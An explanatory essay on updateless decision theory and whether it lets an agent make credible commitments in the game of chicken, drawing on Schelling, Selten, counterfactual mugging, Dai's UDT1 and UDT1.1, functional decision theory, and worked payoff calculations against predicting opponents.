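# Updateless decision theory and the credibility of commitments in games of chicken

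## What is the game of chicken, and what makes a commitment in it credible?

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way, and both suffer badly if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two young drivers steer fast cars at each other, and the first to turn aside is the "chicken". Game theorists borrowed the contest as a model for other confrontations, from two trucks on a one-lane road to two nuclear powers in a crisis. In all of them, a player who could bind herself never to give way, and prove it, would seem to have won already. Decision theorists have since asked whether a player could get the same advantage just by reasoning in a certain way. One candidate is updateless decision theory, under which an agent carries out the plan that looked best before it received any information.

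### The payoffs and the equilibria

The two players, Alice and Bob, each choose to dare (hold course) or swerve. The table lists Alice's payoff first and Bob's second. Each payoff measures how much that player values the outcome.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin use the same payoffs, except that they leave the loss when both players swerve as an unspecified number between 0 and 1. The exact figure matters little, because the ranking of the outcomes is what makes the game chicken. Each player's best outcome is to dare while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone, and last the crash. Alice's best move depends on Bob's, unlike in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where one move is best whatever the other player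 does. If Bob swerves, she does better to dare (0 against −0.5), and if he dares, she does much better to swerve (−1 against −10).

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes: Alice dares and Bob swerves, or Bob dares and Alice swerves. Both players swerving is not an equilibrium, because either one could do better by daring instead.

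There is also a third equilibrium, in which both players randomize. Suppose Bob dares with probability *q*. Alice's expected payoff is −10*q* if she dares and −1 × *q* − 0.5 × (1 − *q*), or −0.5 − 0.5*q*, if she swerves. She is willing to randomize only if the two are equal, which happens at *q* = 1/19, and the same calculation applies to Bob. Each then expects −10/19, or about −0.53, which is slightly worse than the −0.5 each would get if they agreed to swerve. They crash in one game out of 361, and both swerve in about nine games out of ten.

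Alice cannot tell from the table which equilibrium to expect. The textbook chapter *Game Theory* points out that either move is defensible given a suitable belief about the opponent, and that the puzzle is where such a belief could come from. Sometimes it comes from custom. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, analyses a close relative of chicken in which two people may each claim a valuable asset, and a fight harms both. If an arbitrator whom both recognize tosses a coin and names Alice, Bob expects her to claim and so defers, and she claims because she expects him to defer. The arbitrator needs no power to punish anyone. But where no custom or arbitrator exists, or where Bob dislikes the verdict, a player may try to settle the question by her own action.

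### Moving first

Suppose Alice moves first and Bob sees her move. If she dares, he must choose between −1 and −10, so he swerves. If she swerves, he can get 0 by daring or −0.5 by swerving, so he dares. Alice is therefore choosing between 0 and −1, and she dares. Bob is free to react to her move, but this doesn't help him. Economists call this a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied such games in the 1930s. The leader predicts how the follower will respond to each of her options, then picks the one that gives her the best outcome.

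Most confrontations have no fixed order of moves, but Alice can create one by pulling off her steering wheel and throwing it out of the window while Bob watches. Bob then knows that her car will go straight, and he faces the follower's choice.

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gave the general account of such tactics. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "not a dollar more" won't persuade a seller who knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, and a seller who has seen the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has strengthened his position purely by making some of his own outcomes worse.

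Alice could do the same with a bond, a deposit worth *F* to her that she loses if she swerves. If Bob dares, swerving gives her −1 − *F* and daring gives her −10, so the bond changes her choice only if *F* is more than 9. With a bond of 10, she dares whatever Bob does, so Bob swerves, and she gets 0 and keeps her deposit. With a bond of 8, she would still rather swerve if Bob dares (−9 against −10), and Bob knows this. Schelling (1980) uses another game in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to show that a player won't bother with a penalty too small to change his final choice, because he would only be imposing a loss on himself. Throwing out the steering wheel is the extreme case, because Alice then can't swerve at all.

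In the same book, Schelling treats the power to commit oneself as equivalent to having the first move. The essay explains this using the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about which of two parties to an accident was the last who could have prevented it. If Alice speeds up until she can no longer stop, she leaves Bob with the last chance to avert the crash, and he can do so only by letting her win.

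### Why an announcement is not enough

Now suppose Alice keeps her steering wheel and only tells Bob that she will never swerve. The weakness of this is clearest when Bob moves first and Alice sees his move before making her own. She can no longer make an unconditional move before he does, so she needs a threat, which Schelling defines as "a commitment to a strategy for second move". A threat fixes how she will react to Bob's move.

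Alice therefore announces a policy, a full plan that says what she will do for each thing she might observe. Her policy is to dare whether Bob swerves or dares. If Bob believed she would follow it, he would swerve, since −1 is better than −10. But Bob can foresee that once he has dared, Alice would get −1 by swerving and −10 by daring. The threat was meant to influence a choice he would already have made, and carrying it out would gain her nothing. So Bob dares, and Alice swerves and gets −1.

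Checking for a Nash equilibrium is not enough to reveal the flaw. Suppose Bob swerves and Alice holds to her announced policy. Bob would do worse by changing his move, and Alice already gets 0, the highest payoff in the table, so neither can gain by changing alone. The ruinous part of Alice's plan does not reduce her payoff because play never reaches it.

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, closed this gap with the idea of subgame perfection. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onward, provided that the remainder is a game in its own right. Equilibrium plans are subgame perfect if they are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. In the subgame after Bob has dared, Alice's policy requires her to take −10 when she could have −1, so it isn't subgame perfect. We can find subgame perfect plans by working backward from the end of the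 game. Alice would swerve if Bob dared and dare if Bob swerved. Bob foresees this and dares. These plans form the only subgame perfect equilibrium when Bob moves first, and Alice loses in it.

Myerson traces this line of work to Schelling. Game theorists of the 1950s had mostly reduced a game either to a single simultaneous choice of complete plans or to a list of what each group of players could secure by cooperating. Both reductions obscure whether a player would want to carry out her plan when the time came. Schelling's examples depended on this, and Selten and John Harsanyi, who did much to build the later theory, acknowledged his influence.

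*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) gives a simple, extreme example of the same structure. One player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other player can then set off a nuclear explosion that kills them both. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin, because the second player wouldn't choose mutual destruction over a coin once the owner had kept it. If the second player can first install a mechanism that retaliates automatically, the owner hands the coin over and the mechanism never fires. The payoffs and available acts are the same in both versions, except that the second player can no longer reconsider after installing the mechanism.

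Alice's commitment can lack credibility even if she is sincere when she makes it. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on military threats, notes that nations have sometimes made threats sincerely and changed their minds when the moment came. Bob wants to know what reasons Alice will have when she has to choose, and he can work those out from the payoff table.

### What a credible commitment needs

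A commitment is credible if the other player has good reason to expect its maker to carry it out. For Alice's commitment to win her the game, it has to bind her, and Bob has to learn of it while he can still respond.

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, distinguishes three ways to bind oneself, which are reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Discarding the steering wheel is an example of the first, while the bond and reputation are examples of the second. If Alice expects to meet Bob again, and backing down now would reduce her payoffs in later encounters by more than 9, her reputation commits her just as the bond would. This doesn't apply if they play only once.

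Manipulating risk can work even when the risk is small. Suppose Alice fits her car with a device that, if Bob dares, locks her on course with probability *r* and otherwise lets her swerve. Bob then expects −10*r* from daring and −1 from swerving, so any risk above one in ten is enough to deter him. If he dares anyway, Alice expects about −1.9 at that level of risk, compared with −10 if the device were sure to lock. But she must install the device beforehand and be unable to switch it off, because once Bob has dared she would rather swerve and take −1 than run the risk.

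Bonds and bets can also be undone. In the story of the house, the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling observes more generally that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment behind it, and that any loophole the threatened party can see weakens the commitment from the start. Dutta (2024) builds a formal bargaining model on Schelling's theory in which commitment comes from the cost of conceding. In some of its equilibria, the players make incompatible demands, hold out for a while, and then concede despite the cost. A commitment that can be broken at a finite cost may therefore only delay concession.

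Even a perfectly binding commitment has no effect on Bob if he doesn't know about it, as when Alice throws her steering wheel out of the side of the car he can't see. Landis and Schwartzbach discuss the British "letters of last resort", secret letters in which an incoming prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. The possibility that the letters order retaliation may deter an attacker, but a particular letter can affect the attacker's choice only if the attacker knows its contents. Schelling adds that Alice can't just tell Bob she is committed, since a bluffer can use the same words. She must give him evidence. Schelling remarks that one can send a signed cheque by post, but one cannot show over the telephone that the signature is genuine.

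Alice's commitment can also fail because of timing. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter in a society where a certain oath is absolutely binding. The oath takes effect when the writer signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may therefore sign before hearing from the other, which binds them both to incompatible demands. In chicken, this means both players have thrown out their steering wheels and each gets −10. The same happens whenever Bob commits himself before Alice's message reaches him. Schelling writes that a threat cannot deter someone who is already committed, and only makes the disaster certain. On his account, the best defence against a threat is therefore to act before the other side makes it, which gives both players a motive to hurry.

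Some of the most effective players in this literature are credible because they seem irrational, not because they have changed their circumstances like the players described so far. Schelling suggests that a man who knocks at the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot. *Game Theory* describes a driver whom everyone knows to be insane and who will go straight no matter what, so a sensible opponent swerves and the madman wins. The chapter also repeats stories that during the Cold War the CIA leaked false reports that the American president was an alcoholic, while the KGB doctored medical records to make Leonid Brezhnev look senile, each side hoping the other would expect senseless retaliation.

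Drivers who seem mad can keep their steering wheels and still make opponents swerve, because of what the opponents know, or think they know, about how such drivers decide. But a driver who really is mad also crashes into anyone who fails to swerve, and most people cannot fake madness well. An updateless agent is supposed to be sane. She dislikes the crash exactly as much as the payoff table indicates, but she chooses the policy that does best as a whole, judged from before the game began, and does not reconsider it after seeing Bob dare. The question is whether deciding this way can make her commitment credible while she still has a steering wheel.

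## How does an updateless agent choose?

Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a single person makes a single choice, is the usual way to show how updateless choice differs from ordinary decision-making.

Omega, an honest and very accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks Alice for $100 and gives her nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether she would have paid on heads, perhaps by simulating her, and gives her $1,000 if so. Alice knows the rules and will play only once. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money.

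| Alice's policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | $1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the paying policy is worth $450 more than the refusing one. Omega's forecast doesn't have to be perfect for paying to be the better policy. If the forecast is right with probability *p*, a payer averages −50 + 500*p* dollars and a refuser 500(1 − *p*), so paying is better whenever *p* is above 0.55. But once Alice has seen heads, she knows that she won't get the $1,000 whatever she does, and she can only choose between losing $100 and losing nothing.

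The two best-known decision theories both lead her to refuse at this point. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, she picks the act she would most like to learn she had performed. Under both theories, she first updates her probabilities on what she has seen. Once she is certain of heads, paying neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one.

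Yet a causal or evidential agent would have signed a contract to pay if someone had offered it early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on LessWrong, the forum where much of this theory developed, describes a case in which Omega has already scanned Alice's brain for its simulation, but nobody has seen the coin. A causal agent refuses to sign at this point, because she can't affect a scan that already exists and signing would cost her $50 on average. An evidential agent still signs, provided she takes her own decision as evidence of what the simulation will do. Even on heads, Alice may pay under either theory if she suspects that she might be the simulated Alice, whose answer determines what the real one receives.

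This pattern is called dynamic inconsistency, because the agent would choose differently if she could commit early than she does in the moment. People who set an alarm and switch it off in the morning are inconsistent in a similar way, but their wants have changed overnight. Alice wants money as much after the toss as before it, and only her probabilities have changed.

### The rule

Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the inconsistency by having Alice judge her policies from her prior, the probabilities she held before making any observation. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009, and it now exists in several versions. In the standard one, Alice chooses the policy π that maximises

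Σ *P*(*o* | π) · *U*(*o*)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, *U*(*o*) is how much she values that outcome, and *P*(*o* | π) is its prior probability if she follows π. In counterfactual mugging, the paying policy gives her a half chance of −$100 and a half chance of $1,000. She therefore adopts it, and when she sees heads she does what it prescribes for heads. She pays without having signed anything. An updateful agent, by contrast, recalculates after each observation and drops the outcomes she has ruled out.

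Often the two kinds of agent behave identically, and a little algebra shows when. Write *x* for an observation and π(*x*) for what Alice's policy tells her to do when she makes it. Suppose that her policy has no bearing on which observation she makes, and that what happens after an observation depends only on what she does there. The sum then splits into a separate part for each observation:

Σ *P*(*x*) · [ Σ *P*(*o* | *x*, π(*x*)) · *U*(*o*) ]

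Alice can maximise the part in square brackets separately for each *x*, and *P*(*x*) only scales it. Her best action on seeing *x* is therefore the one an updateful agent would take. The two can differ only if at least one of the suppositions fails.

In counterfactual mugging, what Alice receives on tails depends on what she would do on heads. *UDT1.01*, an essay on turning UDT into a usable algorithm, calls this a cross-branch effect. The essay contrasts it with retroactive effects, in which the agent's policy changes how likely she is to face a given situation.

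XOR blackmail, one of the essay's examples of a retroactive effect, shows that an updateless agent doesn't always pay. Alice's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost her $10,000. A predictor sends her a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. If her policy is to pay, she gets the letter whenever the house has no termites, which is 99% of the time, so she loses an average of $99 to the letters and $100 to termites. If her policy is to refuse, she gets the letter only when the house has termites, and she loses an average of just $100, so an updateless Alice refuses. An evidential agent holding the letter would pay, because paying would be evidence that her house has no termites, even though it has no effect on whether they are there.

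Chicken can also have a retroactive effect, because if Bob can foresee Alice's policy, how she would respond to a dare affects how likely he is to dare. Subgame perfection, which requires her plan to be sensible from every point onward, leaves this out because it treats each point as already reached. LessWrong describes UDT as partly a way of dropping that requirement. In its example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, which would leave her worse off too. If he steals something small, the standard advice is to let it go. Under UDT, carrying out the threat can be rational if Bob is unlikely to steal from people who carry out such threats, because Alice will then rarely have to do so.

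### From the best output to the best policy

In Dai's original version, now known as UDT1, the agent does not choose a whole policy. Dai pictured the agent as a program that takes an input, containing everything it remembers and perceives, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program, possibly in several places. Omega's simulation of Alice would be one of those places.

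McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formal statement. On receiving an input *X*, the agent scores each possible output *Y* by

EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

and returns the output with the highest score. Here *E* is a complete history of how the world might run. *M*, which Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of that history if the agent were to return *Y* on input *X*. The agent doesn't throw out the histories in which it receives some other input. If its output on *X* makes no difference to them, they add the same amount to every score and drop out of the comparison. If it does make a difference, as with the $1,000 on tails, they count.

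Dai had assumed that an agent that found the best output for each input would also find the best overall mapping from inputs to outputs. He later presented a counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. In it, two copies of the same agent share a goal. One receives the input 1 and the other the input 2, and each must answer A or B without communicating. They succeed only if their answers differ.

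The copy that receives 1 cannot determine from the problem whether A is a good answer, because that depends on what the other copy says on receiving 2. If it reasons that the other copy is in the same position and will probably reason the same way, it has some reason to expect a matching answer, which would be a failure. For example, if it finds A and B equally good and breaks the tie alphabetically, and the other copy does the same, both say A and they fail.

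In Dai's repaired version, UDT1.1, the agent compares complete mappings before it looks at its input. Here there are four: A on both inputs, B on both, A on 1 with B on 2, and B on 1 with A on 2. The two mixed mappings succeed and are equally good, so the agent still needs a tie-break. But both copies face the same tie and break it the same way, choosing, say, A on 1 and B on 2. Each copy then applies that mapping to its own input, so they give different answers. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the mapping *f* that maximises Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*), then returns *f*(*X*).

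UDT1 can fail even without the tie. Suppose both copies would rather have A on 1 and B on 2 than the reverse. The first copy still can't deduce from its own answer of A that the other will answer B. A programmer could give it a mathematical intuition that happens to predict this, but then the programmer would have solved the problem instead of the agent.

In an example from LessWrong, UDT1 can settle on a plainly worse result. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets the money only if a simulation shows that it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent treats its choice in that other case as independent of this one, and thinks it would take the $20 there with probability *q*. Then asking for $20 is worth 20*q* and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*), so the agent asks for $10 whenever *q* is below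 one third, which confirms its expectation that it would probably not take the $20. A UDT1.1 agent compares "always $20" with "always $10" and takes the $20.

*UDT1.01* explains the failure with game theory. We can treat the agent in each situation as a separate player, with all the players sharing one payoff. "Everyone asks for $10" is then a Nash equilibrium, but not the best outcome for the players. The agent avoids this equilibrium by choosing its policy as a whole.

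Comparing every policy takes an enormous amount of computation. If an agent has two possible observations and two possible acts at each step, its policy must include an instruction for every history it might see. Over three steps there are seven histories and 128 policies to compare. Over ten steps there are 1,023 histories and about 10 to the power 308 policies. Nobody could run UDT1.1 in this form on a problem of realistic size, so it works better as a standard for what the agent should do than as a method for finding out. In one round of chicken, however, Alice has only four policies to compare.

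### What it means for an outcome to depend on a policy

*P*(*o* | π) doesn't specify why an outcome should be more or less likely under a given policy. Suppose Alice's policy is to pay Omega. She might treat this as evidence about what Omega's simulation will do, as she would treat a twin's habits as evidence about her own. She might count only the policy's physical effects, such as those of adopting it before Omega scans her. Or she might think of herself and the simulation as two runs of one computation. The computation then has a single output, and she chooses as though she were deciding it in both places at once.

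*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats how an agent chooses as a separate question from whether it is updateless. The paper calls the three approaches evidential, causal and functional. Each has an updateful and an updateless form, and the paper compares the resulting six theories on three standard problems.

In Newcomb's problem, Alice can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box. The transparent version has the same rules, except that Alice can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the million-dollar box if it expects her to take only that box when she sees it is full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she plays against an agent with identical source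 code. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
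| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

With transparent boxes, all the updateless agents take one box and all the updateful agents take both. An agent who takes both gets $11,000 on average, since the predictor usually leaves the big box empty, while an agent committed to taking only the big box when it is full averages $990,010. As in counterfactual mugging, causal and evidential updateful agents would bind themselves in advance if they could.

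In the twin prisoner's dilemma, being updateless makes no difference. Alice observes nothing before she moves, so she has nothing to update on, and her decision depends on whether she thinks of her twin's choice as depending on hers. Much the same is true of a single round of chicken in which the players move simultaneously. If Alice has no information about Bob's move and he cannot predict hers, she makes the same calculation whether she is updateless or updateful. UDT can give her an advantage only if one of them knows something about the other.

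The standard names "evidential decision theory" and "causal decision theory" refer to the updateful forms. Functional decision theory is the updateless form in the last row of the table. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, set it out with his colleague Nate Soares. It grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. The central instruction of that theory, given in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, is to choose as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. Dai's theory began partly as a guess at what Yudkowsky, who was slow to publish, had in mind. An agent following timeless decision theory still chooses an act based on what she now knows. She takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem but would refuse Omega after seeing heads.

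Functional decision theory and UDT are harder to tell apart. As published, functional decision theory has the agent choose the best output for her current observation, as in UDT1, although MacDermott and colleagues simplify it to a choice of whole policies. The sources disagree about how Dai understands dependence. LessWrong places UDT closer to evidential decision theory and cites Soares. He recalls that Dai doesn't accept functional decision theory's causal diagrams and hopes to get the right answers by conditioning on uncertain logical facts. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group UDT with functional decision theory, partly because of a problem called the smoking lesion.

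In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking is harmless. Smoking is evidence of having the lesion, so an evidential agent may abstain. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* argues that an updateless agent would smoke. On Dai's picture, the agent chooses as if writing her own program from scratch, which rules out a lesion that has already written part of it. One reader replied that this looked like cheating, since it changes the problem to get the desired answer.

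Functional decision theory is also hard to use in practice, because Alice must know how the world would differ if her computation had a different result. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody has a general procedure for finding this out, even in principle. Updateless evidential decision theory needs only ordinary correlations between policies and outcomes, and they think it is probably an adequate substitute. I find their case persuasive for chicken, because Alice needs to know how often players like Bob dare against players with her policy, and she could learn that from a record of past games.

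More fundamentally, critics object to the idea that an agent should pay or leave money behind when she can see that it gains her nothing. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, traces the dispute to different ideas of what makes a choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, so people who become millionaires in the transparent-box problem must be doing something right. On the standard view, the predictor rewards irrational people, and anyone looking at two full boxes should take both. Philosophers have a similar debate about resolute choice, the practice of sticking to an earlier plan against one's present judgement. Bob doesn't have to settle these debates, because he only needs to know which rule Alice follows, whether or not it is rational.

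### Does an updateless agent learn?

According to Yudkowsky, an updateless agent learns by responding to new information in the way her earlier self would have wanted. Although the word "updateless" suggests otherwise, he holds that she does not ignore evidence and should never need to avoid information in case it weakens her resolve.

An updateless agent can respond to evidence without replacing its prior, because the policy it chooses from that prior specifies how to respond to each observation. Suppose someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, and before each draw an updateless agent, Alice, states the probability that the next ball is red. Her score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appears, so a perfect score is zero. If she always says one half, she scores −10 over the ten balls. If she always states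 the proportion of red balls left, she scores about −7.98, whatever the order of the draws. This is her best policy as judged from the prior, and it has her say 4/9 after a first red ball, just as an updateful agent would.

The same is true in chicken when Alice sees Bob's move before making her own. With a firm policy, she dares whatever he does, and with a yielding policy, she dares if he swerves and swerves if he dares. If Bob decides by tossing a fair coin, her policy has no effect on his move. The firm policy gets her 0 when he swerves and −10 when he dares, an average of −5, while the yielding policy gets her 0 and −1, an average of −0.5. An updateless Alice therefore chooses the yielding policy against this Bob.

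If Bob dares, an updateless agent with a firm policy knows that he has dared and that she will lose 10 if they crash. She still gives weight to the games in which he would have swerved, because she is carrying out a policy that she chose for all the games together.

She can't use the observation to reconsider how much weight those other games deserve. Her prior determines in advance which information will change her behaviour, and how. Letting her move depend on Bob's protects her from a crash, but it may also give him a reason to dare. There is no general rule for when the protection is worth the risk, and two updateless agents with different priors can reach opposite answers. The prior also has to cover mathematical facts she hasn't yet worked out, a difficulty known as logical uncertainty.

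In chicken, the most important part of Alice's prior is her forecast of how Bob will respond to each of her policies. UDT doesn't supply this forecast. AlephNeil describes the theory as a method for a single decision-maker, who must treat everyone else as a mechanism to predict rather than a reasoner whose point of view she might take. If Bob's move is as random as a coin flip, she should yield. If he studies her policy before he moves, her policy influences his move, and refusing to yield can be the better choice.

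## Does an updateless agent beat an opponent who can predict it?

When Bob moved first in the earlier example, Alice told him she would dare whatever he did. He didn't believe her, so he dared, and she lost. Now suppose Bob can predict exactly how she would reply to each of his moves. Macé, Clifton and Kollin use this version of chicken to study updateless agents. Bob moves first and does whatever is best for him given his prediction. Alice sees his move and then makes her own.

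Alice has four policies, because she can reply to each of Bob's two moves in two ways.

| Alice's policy | Bob's payoff if he swerves | Bob's payoff if he dares | What Bob does | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm: always dare | −1 | −10 | swerves | 0 |
| Yielding: do the opposite of Bob | −1 | 0 | dares | −1 |
| Always swerve | −0.5 | 0 | dares | −1 |
| Copy Bob | −0.5 | −10 | swerves | −0.5 |

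If Alice's policy is firm, Bob foresees a crash if he dares, so he swerves and she wins. If her policy is yielding, he foresees that she will swerve, so he dares and she gets −1. An updateless Alice compares the payoffs in the last column and chooses the firm policy, which never leads to a crash against this Bob.

An updateful Alice ends up with the yielding policy without choosing it, because once she has seen Bob's move, she prefers the replies that make up that policy. Bob can predict those replies, whatever she intends beforehand.

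Bob still moves first in time, but his move now depends on Alice's policy, which makes her the Stackelberg leader. His ability to predict Alice would equally support a truce: if her policy were to copy his move, both would swerve and get −0.5. The firm policy gets her half a point more than that and leaves Bob worse off.

### Commitment without a device

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls this kind of advantage "costless commitment". A functional agent facing an accurate predictor treats her own decision process as if it were a public commitment. She does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, without needing a chance to bind herself beforehand. In chicken, Alice therefore needs neither the bond nor the discarded steering wheel.

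Topper's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds Alice stranded in the desert and will take her to town if he expects her to pay him $1,000 on arrival. He judges correctly 70% of the time, and she values being left behind at −$1,000,000. Her expected payoff is −$300,700 if she is disposed to pay and −$700,000 if she is disposed to keep the money once she is safe.

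Topper also ran simulations in which agents that earned more left more copies of themselves. In one-off prisoner's dilemmas, each agent received a signal about the other's type. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, functional agents always defected and did no better than causal ones. They began to take over at about 65%. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time, functional agents took over even when the population started out entirely causal. With those prizes, leaving the smaller one behind is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than 10/19 (about 53%) of the time.

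None of Topper's three games is chicken, where a mistaken prediction does much more harm. If the driver wrongly takes an honest hitchhiker for a dishonest one, he leaves her in the desert, but she doesn't also have to pay him. In chicken, if Bob wrongly predicts that Alice will swerve, he dares, and she has to carry out her threat and crash.

### When Bob dares anyway

Bob may be a committed opponent, who dares whatever Alice's policy is. He needn't be irrational to do this. He may have thrown out his steering wheel before Alice arrived, or he may hold a principle of fairness that he won't give up.

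Suppose a share *p* of Alice's possible opponents are committed and the rest are perfect predictors. With the firm policy, she gets 0 against each predictor and −10 against each committed opponent, an average of −10*p*. With the yielding policy, she gets −1 against everyone, because both kinds of opponent dare. The firm policy is therefore better only if *p* is below 1/10. If one opponent in twenty is committed, the firm policy averages −0.5, but if one in five is, it averages −2 and yielding would be better.

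Alice should yield if the share of committed opponents is greater than her loss from giving way divided by her loss from a crash. If the loss from a crash were 1,000 instead of 10, this threshold would fall from one opponent in ten to one in a thousand. Alice has to estimate the share of committed opponents in her prior, which she can do only if she has thought of the possibility that an opponent might be committed.

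Now suppose that nobody is committed, but Bob's forecast is right only with probability *a*, whichever policy Alice has. If she is firm and he is right, he swerves and she gets 0. If he is wrong, he expects her to yield, so he dares and they crash. Her average is −10(1 − *a*). If she is yielding and he is right, he dares and she gets −1. If he is wrong, he takes her for a firm player and swerves, and she dares and gets 0. Her average is −*a*. The firm policy is better if

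−10(1 − *a*) > −*a*, or 11*a* > 10,

so Bob must be right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. A predictor who is right nine times out of ten is not quite good enough, because Alice would average −1 by being firm and −0.9 by yielding. She can tolerate slightly fewer mistaken predictors than committed opponents, because a yielding Alice sometimes profits when Bob mistakes her for a firm one.

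When both problems are present, the firm policy is better if (1 − *p*)(11*a* − 10) > 9*p*, where *a* is now the accuracy of the uncommitted opponents.

| Accuracy of the predictors | Firm policy is better if the share of committed opponents is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 95% | 4.8% |
| 91% | 0.1% |
| 90% | never |

These figures assume that Bob acts on his forecast however unreliable it is. Brams and Kilgour, in *Stabilizing unstable outcomes in prediction games*, make the same assumption about a predictor who is right more than half the time, although the two classes of game they analyse don't include chicken. A more careful Bob would allow for errors in his forecast. Daring gets him −10 if Alice is firm and 0 if she yields, while swerving gets him −1 either way, so he should dare only if he thinks the chance that she is firm is below one in ten.

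That chance depends on both his forecast and how common firm players are. Suppose his forecasts are right 80% of the time, and 2% of the players he meets are firm and the rest are yielding. Only about 7.5% of those he classifies as firm really are, so he dares against them too, and a firm Alice crashes even when he has read her correctly. If half the players are firm, a fifth of those he classifies as yielding are actually firm. That is too many for him to risk a crash, so he swerves against everyone, and Alice wins even when he misreads her. The first firm players in a population of yielding ones are therefore in the worst position. Topper notes a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where a signal that the other player is a functional agent means little if such agents are rare.

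### How Bob could know her policy

If Alice is a computer program, Bob might read her source code or run a copy of her to see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes several ways this could fail. Whoever supplies the code could give Bob a fake, or change the real program after sharing it. The program might also behave differently if it can distinguish a simulation from the real game, and its owner may have secrets to protect. In chicken, a yielding player would gain by passing off a firm player's code as her own, so Bob has the same reason to doubt the code as he had to doubt Alice's announcement.

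Topper argues that people are partly transparent to each other, even though they have no source code to share. Poker players study faces as well as cards, and people judge a stranger's honesty from nervousness or confidence. This might allow cooperation in a game that requires only 65% accuracy. A firm policy in chicken would help only if people could read each other far more accurately than that.

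Bob could also look at Alice's past games, but he would learn very little from most of them. The firm and yielding policies prescribe the same move when an opponent swerves, so a long run of easy victories is consistent with both. They differ only when an opponent dares, and then a firm Alice can reveal her policy only by crashing. She could build a reputation this way over many games, but she would lose 10 in each crash.

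Finally, Bob could work out Alice's policy from theory. He would need to know that she is updateless, what she believes about players like him, and how accurate she thinks their forecasts are. Her beliefs matter because an updateless Alice facing a perfect predictor will be firm if she thinks 5% of opponents are committed, but will yield if she thinks 20% are.

### Why Bob might refuse to look

A perfect predictor loses to a firm Alice because he can predict her. Game theorists have found similar cases. Kovařík et al. give an example in which a player is worse off for being able to simulate the other, even though simulating is free and voluntary. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* counts six games, out of the 78 distinct games with two players and two moves each, in which one player's omniscience leads to a worse outcome for that player when the other knows about it.

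Bob might therefore prefer not to know. In the driving version, he can forestall the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold. He could also carry a scanner that beeps if her car swerves, so that he learns her move without learning whether she could have chosen another. If both drivers do this, they are back in the original game, and neither has a reason to remove the steering wheel. A player who expects his opponent to be updateless could similarly decline to simulate her.

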